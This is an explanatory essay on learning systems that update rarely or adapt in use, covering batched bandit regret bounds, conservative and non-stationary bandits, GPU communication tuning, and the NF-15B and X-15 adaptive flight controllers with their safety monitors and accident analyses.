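Suppose one treatment for an illness cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%, but nobody knows which is which. Regret is the total value lost compared with a benchmark. Here the benchmark is always giving the better treatment, so each patient who gets the worse one adds an average of 0.1 lost cures. Splitting 1,000 patients evenly would lose 50 cures on average. Settling on one treatment early avoids most of that loss if the choice is right and nearly doubles it if the choice is wrong.

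If doctors can reconsider after every patient, a good policy keeps regret to the order of √*T* for *T* patients, whatever the difference between the treatments. Regret is greatest when that difference is about 1/√*T*, because doctors would soon notice a larger one and a smaller one would matter little.

Researchers running a trial can seldom reconsider so often, because results take months to arrive. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) divided the patients into *M* batches and let the policy change only between them. Their policy gives each treatment to half of a batch and then runs a statistical test. If one treatment is clearly better, every later patient receives it. If no test shows a clear difference, the last batch gets whichever treatment has the higher average, since results from that batch would come too late to use.

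With well-chosen batch sizes, the worst-case regret is of order

*T*ᵖ, where *p* = 1/(2 − 2¹⁻ᴹ)

For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

| Batches | *p* | Worst-case regret | Patients treated before each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | no change possible |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
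| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
| Unlimited | 1/2 | 1,000 | after every patient |

Three changes of policy, which make four batches, bring the regret within a factor of 1.6 of unlimited updating.

The reason is how the batches grow. After *t* patients, doctors can reliably detect only differences larger than about 1/√*t*. An undetected difference causes a loss of at most about that much per patient, so the loss over a batch that starts after patient *t* and ends at patient *t*′ is at most about *t*′/√*t*. To keep this limit equal to *A* in every batch, each batch should end at *A*√*t*. The first ends at *A*, the second at *A* to the power 1.5, the third at *A* to the power 1.75, and so on. The power approaches 2, so with a few batches *A* needs to be only slightly larger than √*T* for the last one to reach patient *T*.

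With *M* batches, regret exceeds √*T* by a factor of *T* to the power 1/(2(2ᴹ − 1)). Each extra batch roughly halves that power, and the factor becomes a small constant once 2ᴹ is about log *T*. This takes about log₂ log *T* batches, or four for a million patients and five for a trillion.

The timing of a learner's updates matters as much as their number. If a million patients were divided into four equal batches, the first review would come after 250,000 of them had been treated. Half of those would have received the worse treatment. In the example with cure rates of 60% and 50%, that means 12,500 fewer cures than if all of them had received the better one.

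Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of treatments and proved that about log log *T* batches are both necessary and sufficient. They also found that choosing review dates based on earlier results hardly improves the worst case. A manufacturer that must set its update dates in advance would therefore lose little worst-case performance.

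Regret can be much higher when someone else sets the review dates. By one of Gao and colleagues' lower bounds, worst-case regret is at least proportional to the largest value of *t*′/√*t*, where *t* and *t*′ are the patient counts at two consecutive reviews. With reviews after 100 and 500,000 patients, that value is about 50,000, compared with 2,700 for three well-spaced batches. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) studies imposed dates, such as those in a trial that releases data only at irregular interim reviews, and derives a measure of how much a given set of dates multiplies the regret.

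The log log result also concerns only the worst case. If the difference between the treatments is large and stays the same as *T* grows, unlimited updating keeps regret to the order of log *T*, far below √*T*. Matching this lower regret takes more batches. In Perchet and colleagues' bound, *M* batches multiply the regret by (*T*/log *T*) to the power 1/*M*. For a million patients, the multiplier is about 16 with four batches and about 2 with 14. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) also gives the number of batches needed as around log *T*.

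A method that chooses its own dates can sometimes need fewer of them. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) describes a policy that achieves both kinds of guarantee, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing *T*. It never needs more than about log *T* batches, and for a given set of treatments the expected number grows only as log log *T*.

Simulations support the theory reasonably well. With normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, Perchet and colleagues found that five batches gave less regret than UCB2, a standard algorithm that used roughly 50. UCB2 generally did better with other kinds of outcome, except when extreme values were common, but it would take too long for most trials. In a study that measured infections six months after treatment, UCB2 could have needed 56 batches, or 28 years, while the batched policy would have taken 18 months. In Gao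 and colleagues' tests with three treatments and 50,000 patients, using four batches worked nearly as well as updating after every patient.

### Few retrainings are not always few changes

A useful system takes each patient's age, test results and history into account. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, show that about log log *T* retrainings are still enough for near-optimal regret, provided that outcomes depend linearly on these features and that the relation stays fixed.

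Their system's behaviour can still change between retrainings, however. To decide where experiments are most needed, it uses a record of the patients it has seen and the treatments it has chosen. Two identical patients could therefore get different treatments a week apart, even if the model received no new outcomes in between. A regulator that counted only retrainings would miss these changes.

Several earlier methods held the whole rule fixed between retrainings and also achieved near-optimal regret. They generally needed much more computing, because they had to plan all their experiments in advance. In this problem, then, stricter predictability increases computing time more than it harms decisions.

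Reinforcement learning is harder because each action also affects the situation in which the system makes its next choice. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that keeps two copies of these estimates. The system revises one copy after every episode (one complete run of the task) and uses the other to choose actions, updating that second copy less and less often.

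At first, the second copy updates its estimate for an action in a given situation every time the system tries that action there. Later, it updates only when the number of tries has grown by a set percentage since the last update. With the paper's settings and ten-step episodes, it updates on each of the first 1,000 tries and then after every increase of about 0.45%. The estimate has changed about 2,500 times by the millionth try, and only about 1,500 more times by the billionth. The guaranteed regret is of the same order as for a system that always acts on its newest estimates.

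Bai and colleagues were partly motivated by medicine, where experts may have to approve each new policy before anyone uses it. No approval process could keep up with thousands of changes for a single situation. Bai and colleagues also prove that any method whose average regret shrinks towards zero must make a number of changes at least proportional to steps × situations × actions, so a large problem needs many changes however the designer spaces them.

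Frequent learning may add little in practice, as a system from NVIDIA shows. The graphics processors that train a large AI model constantly exchange data, and NVIDIA's communication library uses a frozen formula to predict the fastest method for each exchange. *NCCL-BOT* (Shteingart, Sapio and colleagues, 2026) added a bandit algorithm that learns from measured times. On recorded timings, the formula's choices took 6.1% longer on average than the best ones, and the bandit's took 1.6% longer.

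Turning learning off for messages smaller than one mebibyte, which covers 11 of the 26 sizes in the test, reduced the loss further, to 1.15%. The formula was already right for those messages, so experiments could only waste time. Another version moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards each measurement. When it applied measurements in batches every millisecond, which means far fewer updates for short exchanges, its average loss was 1.11%, compared with 1.21% when it updated after every exchange.

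Rare large losses became somewhat worse, with the loss exceeded in only 1% of cases rising from 5.7% to 8.0%, but the team kept the more frequent updates. The recorded timings, however, assumed that updates took no time. In live tests, synchronizing the processors' estimates took 0.5 to 0.9 milliseconds each time, and the learning systems were slower than the ordinary library on every small message. Where to stop learning also has to depend on the hardware, because on newer processors the formula also made mistakes with small messages.

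### A limit on losses during learning

Even a policy that changes rarely may do badly while it experiments. A designer can instead let it change at any time but require that its total results never fall far below those of an existing system. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to let its revenue fall more than 10% below the current level at any point.

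If the current version earns *μ*₀ per visitor on average and *μ*(*s*) is the average for the version shown to visitor *s*, the requirement is

*μ*(1) + … + *μ*(*t*) ≥ (1 − *α*)*μ*₀*t* for every *t*

where *α* is the share the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right is a budget for experiments. Showing the current version adds *αμ*₀ to the budget, and showing a much worse one reduces it.

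Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows three steps for each visitor:

1. It finds the version with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the best average that the data still make plausible.
2. It calculates what the budget would be after showing that version, using the lowest plausible average for each of the new versions.
3. If the result is zero or more, it shows the version. Otherwise it shows the current one.

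Suppose the current version earns 0.5 per visitor and *α* is 0.1. Showing it once adds 0.05 to the budget. A new version might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the algorithm shows the current version nine times before its first experiment. With *α* = 0.01, it would wait for 99 visitors. As evidence grows that a new version earns something, further trials use less of the budget, and a version that proves good enough adds to it.

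With *K* new versions and *n* visitors, the regret is of order

√(*nKL*) + *KL*/(*αμ*₀)

where *L* is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of learning without a floor, and the second is the price of the floor. With four new versions, a million visitors and *L* = 20, the floor adds about 18% to the regret, ignoring constants. With 100 million visitors and the same *L* it adds less than 2%. A simpler method, which shows the current version until it has saved enough to cover all future experiments, would multiply the usual regret by 1/(*αμ*₀), or 20 in this example.

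Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of about *K*/(*αμ*₀), even if the floor applies only to the final total. The algorithm can learn the value of the current version as it runs without changing the order of the regret. The floor holds with high probability, but it applies to average earnings, so an unlucky run of visitors can still push actual revenue below it.

This kind of restriction limits the size of the total loss, whereas a budget for harmful updates limits their number, regardless of size. The drawback is a slow start. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) allows a reserve, a fixed deficit that the owner agrees to accept. A reserve of 0.45 would let the website try a new version on its first visitor. Data from before release can improve the estimates but do not add to the budget.

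A floor on performance offers weaker protection when actions have lasting effects. A website can go back to its old design for the next visitor, but a patient whose condition has worsened may not recover when the standard treatment resumes. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends extra caution about leaving the existing policy, because a poor policy can lead to situations in which even the existing one does badly.

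### When the environment changes

The case for so few updates depends on cure rates staying the same. In the four-batch plan, the last decision comes after 398,000 patients and sets the treatment for the remaining 602,000. If the 60% and 50% treatments swapped cure rates at patient 500,000, the policy would lose 50,000 cures, about 30 times the worst-case regret in the table.

Shteingart and colleagues tested a swap of this kind by making the fastest communication method the slowest partway through a run. The frozen formula lost 45%. A learner that tried each method and then committed permanently to one lost 51%, slightly more than the formula, which never learned. A learner that gradually discounted old measurements lost 6%. The test had only 100 steps and a single change, but it shows that permanent commitment, nearly harmless when conditions are stable, can become the main source of loss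 when they change.

Steady drift also changes how updates should be spaced. Suppose the heart-rate program learns in the background at *a* = 0.1 but releases a new estimate only every *h* steps. Between releases the error grows by *q* per step, so the average error is

*P* + *q*(*h* − 1)/2

With the earlier numbers, this is 0.14 for a release every ten steps and 0.59 for one every 100. If each release carries a fixed penalty *c*, in the same units as the error, the best interval between releases is about √(2*c*/*q*), so quadrupling the drift variance *q* halves the interval. Unlike in a batched bandit, the interval never lengthens with experience, because old evidence keeps becoming less useful.

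Theorists often describe a changing environment by its variation budget, *V*. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), following Besbes and colleagues (2014), calculates *V* by taking the largest change in any action's reward at each point where the environment changes, then adding these up. *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) considers a learner that divides time into blocks and sees outcomes in only part of each. The loss from undetected drift is at most of order *V* times the block length. Shorter blocks reduce that loss but leave fewer outcomes to learn from in each.

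In a simplified calculation, a learner that starts afresh every *h* patients incurs regret of about *Vh* from drift and about *T*/√*h* from relearning. The two are equal when *h* is (*T*/*V*) to the power ⅔. For a million patients and *V* = 1, meaning that cure rates shift by a total of 100 percentage points over the whole period, the learner should start afresh about every 10,000 patients. It then needs about 100 fresh starts instead of three changes of policy, and its total regret is around 20,000 instead of 1,600.

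Restarting a learner at fixed intervals wastes effort if changes are rare. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) restarts only when losses grow larger than a stable environment could produce. The method measures each loss against a best possible reward of 1. A hospital seldom has such a benchmark, since it cannot tell whether a poor policy or sicker patients caused a bad month.

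A designer with a limited number of updates also has to decide when a rise in errors justifies using one. Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues (2025), in *RCCDA*, base this decision on recent errors and a running debt. If a system may update once in ten steps on average, each update adds 0.9 to the debt and each step without one removes 0.1. The system updates when the expected benefit, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses, exceeds the debt plus 0.4. With no debt, the threshold is 0.4, and an update raises it to 1.3. A severe decline in performance can still trigger two updates in quick succession, but the system must then wait longer before a minor decline can trigger a third.

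This rule gave better accuracy than four alternatives on four image and text datasets under several patterns of drift. The debt may help prevent the early false alarms that Dasari found with a simple error threshold. But the rule requires prompt measurements of error, which hospitals often lack. Piaseczny and colleagues also designed it to suit only current data, so it is a poor choice where old conditions return.

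Throwing away all old data after a change can be wasteful too. Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, study a system that is deployed repeatedly, with at most a fraction *ε* of the environment's details changing from one deployment to the next. A delivery robot, for example, might find one street closed and the rest of the city unchanged. For each detail, the learner starts with data from the current deployment and adds data from earlier ones, most recent first, until no single value fits all the estimates.

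If a fraction *ε* of the details changes with each deployment, about 1/*ε* past deployments, with *H* observations in each, are enough to bring the average loss down to order √(*ε*/*H*). This holds as long as *ε* is at most 2 divided by the number of possible situations. For example, with up to 50 situations, *ε* can be 4%. The learner then needs 25 past deployments, and its loss is roughly a fifth of what it would be using current data alone. The guarantee requires the learner to know *ε* and the dates of possible changes. It also requires observations to keep arriving about every action in every situation, whatever the policy does. A hospital that has stopped using a treatment, as in Balcarcel and colleagues' example of the artificial lung, gets no such data on that treatment.

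A performance floor has its own weakness in a changing environment. Wu and colleagues also analysed rewards that can change arbitrarily, though they kept the value of the existing option fixed. The extra regret of their method then grows with 1/(*αμ*₀)² instead of 1/(*αμ*₀), so the multiplier in the website example is 400 instead of 20. They could not say whether a better method would avoid this. If the existing option gets worse, the floor falls with it. For example, a hospital could require a learning system to do nearly as well as a frozen model that is going out of date, like the one at the Perth children's hospital. The system could meet that requirement every year while its forecasts became useless.

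## Flight control that adapts in the air

A hospital can take weeks to check a retrained model, but the pilot of a damaged aircraft needs a working controller within seconds. In a modern fighter, a computer uses a model of how the aircraft responds to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Damage can make that model wrong. An F-15 gets most of its pitch and roll control from two stabilators, the movable horizontal surfaces at the tail. If one jams, pulling back on the stick produces only half the expected pitching force and also makes the aircraft roll.

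Fixed controllers can handle changes that engineers foresee. They commonly use different settings at different speeds and altitudes, and good ones tolerate fairly large errors in the model of the aircraft. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a 1984 crash in which an aircraft's wings changed their sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, making it too unstable for its controller to manage. A controller that learns in flight doesn't need a list of possible failures, because it measures how far the aircraft's response differs from the intended one and adjusts itself to reduce the difference.

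### How the NF-15B's controller learned

NASA tested this idea on the NF-15B, a heavily modified F-15. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams, 2004) describes early flights in which a neural network estimated changes in the aerodynamics but the controller did not use the estimates. In a later simulation that used the estimates, they improved the aircraft's handling in pitch.

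From 2006, three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, could alter the controller's commands directly. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, describe the system. In pitch and roll it worked in four steps:

1. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movement into the motion that a well-behaved aircraft would produce.
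2. An inverse controller used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate which surface movements should produce that motion.
3. A conventional feedback controller compared the actual motion with the reference and corrected the error. The correction depended on the size of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change.
4. The neural network added a further correction, which it learned from the errors that remained.

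The original design multiplied each network's inputs together in many combinations. For the flights, the engineers removed these products, so each network computed only a weighted sum of inputs such as the pilot's commands and the aircraft's motion. This limited what the networks could learn, but they learned faster and the effect of each weight was easier to analyse.

With *B* for the inputs and *W* for the weights, the network's correction was *W*ᵀ*B*. The weights changed according to

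d*W*/d*t* = −*G*(*ZB* + *L*|*Z*|*W*)

where *Z* is a learning signal calculated from the error. The product *ZB* changes a weight only when its input is active during an error. If the nose rises whenever the pilot rolls, for example, the weight that links roll to pitch will change.

The adaptation gain *G* is the network's learning rate. If it is too high, the weights may swing so sharply that they disturb the aircraft while the pilot is trying to control it.

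The error-modification term, *L*|*Z*|*W*, pulls the weights towards zero. If an input never exceeds *b* in size, this pull is stronger than the learning term for any weight larger than *b*/*L*, so the weights cannot grow without limit. A larger *L* lowers the limit but may stop a weight before it has fully corrected the error.

The engineers added three more restrictions. A dead zone made the network ignore small errors, fixed limits capped each weight, and a separate monitor restricted the network's output.

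### Flights with simulated damage

The NF-15B had canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wings, whose movements helped to keep it stable. Engineers could make the aircraft less stable by changing a multiplier on those movements, which was normally 1. Bosworth measured how close each setting brought the aircraft to instability. Converted from decibels, his results show how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable:

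| Canard multiplier | Tolerable fall without learning | Tolerable fall with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not yet flown |

Learning helped most when the aircraft was least stable, but the pilots noticed some benefit even at −0.5, the mildest of these settings. In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report the pilots' ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 for excellent handling to 10 for loss of control. For holding a precise position in formation, one pilot gave the healthy aircraft 2, the destabilised aircraft 3, and the destabilised aircraft with learning 2. The other gave 1.5, 4 and 2. In a harder task, tracking a turning aircraft, the second pilot found that learning slightly improved pitch control but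 worsened sideways control.

However, the weights did not reliably settle. At a multiplier of −1.5, Bosworth's team repeated a test in which the pilot moved the stick back and forth at increasing speed. The weights changed again, and one reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its control loop had become stronger, and further strengthening could eventually have made the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule measured only the tracking error, so it could not detect a shrinking safety margin until oscillations began.

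This also makes the table less certain than it looks. To calculate the figures with learning, Bosworth held the weights at their average values during the test. He checked that this was a reasonable approximation, but the controller's weights actually kept changing, so the figures describe it only approximately.

The results with a jammed stabilator were worse. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in formation with the left stabilator fixed at its normal position or at one of two offsets from it. These are their ratings for fine tracking, with separate ratings for pitch and roll where the second pilot gave them:

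| Offset of jammed surface | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

Both pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2. Pilot A found that learning made the damaged aircraft more responsive in pitch. With the same −2° failure, pilot B experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and reinforce each other. Pilot B gave a rating of 7, which indicates a major deficiency. Without learning, the three failures had almost the same dynamics, so the different results probably came from what the network had learned on each flight.

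The pilots were also learning. Pilot A's rating of the same failure, without the network, improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight. Bomben and colleagues concluded that practice with smaller failures had prepared the pilots for larger ones, and suggested using guest pilots without this practice. Because the pilots had practiced, the flights may have underestimated how much a learning controller could help a pilot who meets damage for the first time. The practice also made it hard to tell whether the pilot or the network was responsible for an improvement.

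### Rohrs's counterexample

A mathematical proof guaranteed that the NF-15B's errors and weights would stay within bounds, but it applied to a model of the aircraft that left out a real aircraft's delays and vibrations. In the early 1980s, Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how much such omissions can matter.

In their example, an engineer believes that a machine's output *y* responds to a control signal *u* according to

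d*y*/d*t* = −*y* + 2*u*

The engineer wants the machine to behave like a faster reference model with output *y*ₘ, which follows the operator's command *r*:

d*y*ₘ/d*t* = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*

A controller can achieve this with *u* = *ar* − *ky*, where *a* = 1.5 and *k* = 1. An adaptive controller finds *a* and *k* for itself from the error *e* = *y* − *y*ₘ:

d*k*/d*t* = *γey* and d*a*/d*t* = −*γer*

where *γ* is the learning gain. If the engineer's model is correct and nothing disturbs the measurements, the tracking error shrinks to zero for any positive *γ*.

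The real machine also has a fast lag that the engineer left out. Slow signals pass through it almost unchanged, but at about 2.6 cycles per second the two lags together delay the response by half a cycle, so a correction arrives just when the opposite one is needed. With fixed gains, the machine becomes unstable when *k* exceeds about 17, so the correct value of 1 seems to leave a wide margin.

Now suppose that the command stays at 2 and a vibration at that frequency, with an amplitude of 0.5, affects the measured output. The vibration appears in both *e* and *y*, so their product contains its square, which is never negative. *k* therefore rises even when there is no average error to correct. *a* rises with it, which keeps the average output close to the command. For slow learning, the rate is roughly

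d*k*/d*t* ≈ (*γ*/2) × (mean square of the vibration in *y*)

A higher *k* also amplifies the vibration, so the rise accelerates. By the time *k* reaches 10, the vibration is 2.4 times as large as it would be without feedback. With *γ* = 1, *k* goes from 1 to 17 in about 75 seconds. With a vibration one-fifth as large, the same rise takes about half an hour, so a ten-minute test would reveal little. Halving *γ* only doubles the time. Without the hidden lag, *k* would still rise, but no value of *k* would make the machine unstable.

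The example depends on an unfavourable combination of conditions. With a constant command, many pairs of *a* and *k* give the same average output, so the data do not keep *k* near 1. A slowly varying command would help keep both gains in place. But a pilot flying straight and level gives a nearly constant command, and an abrupt manoeuvre can contain the fast signals that cause trouble.

Burken and colleagues found a similar process in the NF-15B. One input to the network was the conventional feedback controller's output, which was calculated from the same error as *Z*. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in only one direction. Signals also took 50 to 60 milliseconds to pass between the learning computer and the flight computer, which caused errors that no weight could remove. The growing weight made the controller overreact, and the resulting oscillation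 produced larger errors, which made the weight grow even faster. Eventually the oscillation could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick.

A revised version removed that input. In a test with the left stabilator jammed, the largest error in roll rate was 7 degrees per second with the revised version, about 14 without learning, and at least that high with the first version. The average rating for fine tracking was 4 without learning, 5 with the first version and 3 with the revised one. These averages came from few flights, but the measured errors support them.

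The new inputs were less closely related to the error, so the revised network needed a higher adaptation gain to learn as fast as before. To make this safer, the engineers reduced the gain automatically during large movements, replacing *G* with

*G*/(1 + *B*ᵀ*RB*)

where *R* sets how much each input counts. The network therefore learned more slowly during abrupt manoeuvres, when errors say less about damage because even a healthy aircraft cannot keep up with the command.

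### What the safeguards cost

Rohrs's example also shows how much accuracy each of the usual safeguards gives up.

A dead zone turns off learning while the error is small. When *k* is 1, the vibration in the example produces an error of about 0.53, so a dead zone of 0.55 would prevent *k* from rising. But if the vibration stopped, the controller would not adapt to a steady error of up to 0.55, more than a quarter of the command.

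The NF-15B's dead zones, meant to prevent unnecessary learning, were 20% larger than the errors of a healthy aircraft in fairly aggressive manoeuvres. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced pilot B's roll oscillation mainly to a weight in the pitch network. They calculated that a larger weight in the roll network would have cured the oscillation, with no apparent drawback. But that weight hardly changed, because every roll error during the task fell inside its dead zone.

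The first version had 23 separate dead zones, so some weights in a network could learn while others could not. The revised version had three, one for each network, and the roll network's dead zone ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. Smaller dead zones let a network respond to smaller errors but also made it more likely to learn from noise.

Leakage pulls each gain steadily back towards zero. In Rohrs's example, it subtracts *γσk* from the rate at which *k* changes, and *γσa* from the rate for *a*. By calculation, preventing instability takes a leakage rate *σ* of at least 0.024, so 0.01 would be too weak. With *σ* = 0.05, *k* settles safely at about 1.2 while the vibration lasts.

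The drawback appears when the vibration stops. If the command remains constant, leakage erases learned adjustments that the controller is not using, bringing *k* down to −0.25 and *a* to 0.25 within about a minute. The controller still seems to be working well, because the output matches the command almost exactly. But the speed of response depends on 1 + 2*k*, which has fallen from 3 to 0.5, so the machine will respond to the next change of command six times more slowly than intended.

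The NF-15B's error-modification term is gentler because it stops shrinking the weights when the error reaches zero. A controller that has found the right weights can therefore keep them, although noise and manoeuvres will still gradually reduce them. The revised version added ordinary leakage, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Burken and colleagues acknowledge that this usually helps, but that there is no principled reason why it always should. They changed several parts of the system at once, so the flights do not show how much the leakage contributed.

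Fixed limits on the gains are the simplest safeguard. If *k* may not exceed 5, the vibration cannot make the machine in Rohrs's example unstable. But if damage left the control surface with a tenth of its normal strength, the right value of *k* would be 10, and the limit would make the response a third slower than intended. A value of 10 would then be safe, because the weakened surface is less able to cause instability, but the limit was set for the undamaged machine and would still rule it out.

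The same thing may have happened on the NF-15B. In the formation flights, one of the pitch weights usually reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought a higher limit might have allowed better tracking. Engineers have to choose such limits before they know what the damage will be, so they still need some of the foresight that learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Monitors that could switch the learning off

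The learning program ran on a single computer with no backup. The greatest danger was a hardover, a fault in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how the flight computers guarded against this.

One monitor tracked the aircraft's state, including its speed, altitude, angles and acceleration. If any value left its approved range, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. In a simulated pitch hardover, this happened too slowly. The monitor switched the network off at 6 g (six times the force of gravity), but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the monitor never switched the network off because sideways acceleration did not reach its limit.

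The engineers therefore added a floating limiter, which monitored the network's commands instead of the aircraft's motion. It surrounded the current command with a slowly moving window. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move. If the command reached the window's edge, the limiter slowed it down and stopped the network from learning. If the command stayed at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the conventional controller took over.

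The floating limiter allowed quick corrections in both directions and slow, lasting ones, but prevented a rapid movement that continued in one direction. With it, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. A limit on the output can therefore make the worst case more predictable even if no one knows what the network has learned.

The limiter also interfered with legitimate use. Pilots had to avoid pulling the stick back faster than the window could move, and Bomben and colleagues report that aggressive flying sometimes switched the network off. In some simulations of the largest failures, when a pilot would need the most help, the limiter disengaged the network almost as soon as the network was turned on.

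The limiter's settings also depended on knowing the failure in advance. The engineers chose how fast the window could move to suit the type and size of a failure they had simulated themselves. With real damage, the system would first have to identify the failure or use a compromise setting. Bomben and colleagues conceded that the amount of tuning the whole system needed "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

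Returning to the conventional controller is a good fallback if the network is faulty and the aircraft is undamaged. If the aircraft is damaged, however, the fallback is a controller designed for its undamaged state. An aviation regulator could predict what the system would do after the network was disengaged, but the pilot might still be unable to land.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from 1959 to 1968, reaching 4,519 miles per hour and 354,200 feet. Of the three built, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96. It crashed on 15 November 1967, the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive controller, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014).

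The MH-96 learned much less than the NF-15B's networks. It adjusted its gains, which determined how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe the rule in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. The controller measured oscillations in its own output at around half a cycle per second, where engineers expected instability to begin. It lowered the gain if the oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain as high as stability seemed to allow.

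An X-15 flew from fairly dense air to the edge of space, where its control surfaces had almost no effect. The MH-96 could adjust across this range without a table of settings for every condition. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. But the MH-96 left little margin for error, and it detected a problem only after an oscillation had begun. Engineers knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain.

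Barshi, Statler and Orr give a timeline of the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and trouble with the controls while the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of flight. Ground controllers told him several times that the flight looked good. At 10:34:01 he reported a spin. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the spin began at about 230,000 feet and close to five times the speed of sound.

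The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. As it fell into denser air, the control surfaces had far more effect, so a gain suited to thin air would have caused severe overcorrection.

Investigators broadly agree that the electrical fault began the sequence and that the MH-96 oscillated during the dive. They disagree about what caused the loss of control before the dive. Barshi and colleagues blame a combination of failures. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for use at high altitude, the instruments did not make the malfunction clear, and ground controllers did not end the mission when they had evidence of trouble. Adams also seems to have misread a two-mode display and forgotten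 to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. In this account, these failures preceded the adaptive controller's oscillations, which destroyed the aircraft.

Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role. In their simulation, the electrical fault made the right-hand control surface on the wing 80% less effective. Much like the real aircraft, the simulated one drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path, and entered a spin while the controller's gains oscillated. They concluded that the MH-96 could not cope with such a large change in the aircraft.

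However, the 80% loss is an assumption, and they had no flight recording from the accident to check it against. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the flight or the recovery from the spin. It shows that one asymmetric fault could have led to a similar crash, but other causes could have produced a similar path. Their claim that a modern adaptive controller would have completed every X-15 flight safely goes well beyond the evidence, because their controller passed a test with the assumed fault that did not include a confused pilot or a misleading display.

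The original accident board speculated that Adams was susceptible to disorientation. But Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this had affected his performance during the climb or the planned manoeuvres, and they put more weight on his extremely high workload.

Barshi and colleagues say that Adams could have prevented the final oscillations by switching off the MH-96. The NF-15B's monitors could stop the learning in a fraction of a second without relying on the pilot. Burken and colleagues say that research on adaptive control, which began in the early 1950s, declined after Adams's crash.

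### Later tests and aviation rules

NASA continued to test adaptive controllers after the NF-15B flights, including on a full-size F-18 described by NASA test pilot James Less. It also returned to the idea behind the MH-96. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, the agency's large Moon rocket, borrows concepts from the X-15. That controller adjusts one overall gain within fixed limits and leaves the rest unchanged. It can correct for fewer kinds of failure than the NF-15B's networks could, but engineers can test the rocket at both limits before launch.

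The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning was stricter, covering only models that finish training before approval and stay frozen in use. A manufacturer could retrain such a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, much as a medical device company does. But there is no time for this when an aircraft is damaged in flight, so a frozen controller depends on its designers having prepared it for that kind of failure.

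## Chatbots whose updates surprised their users

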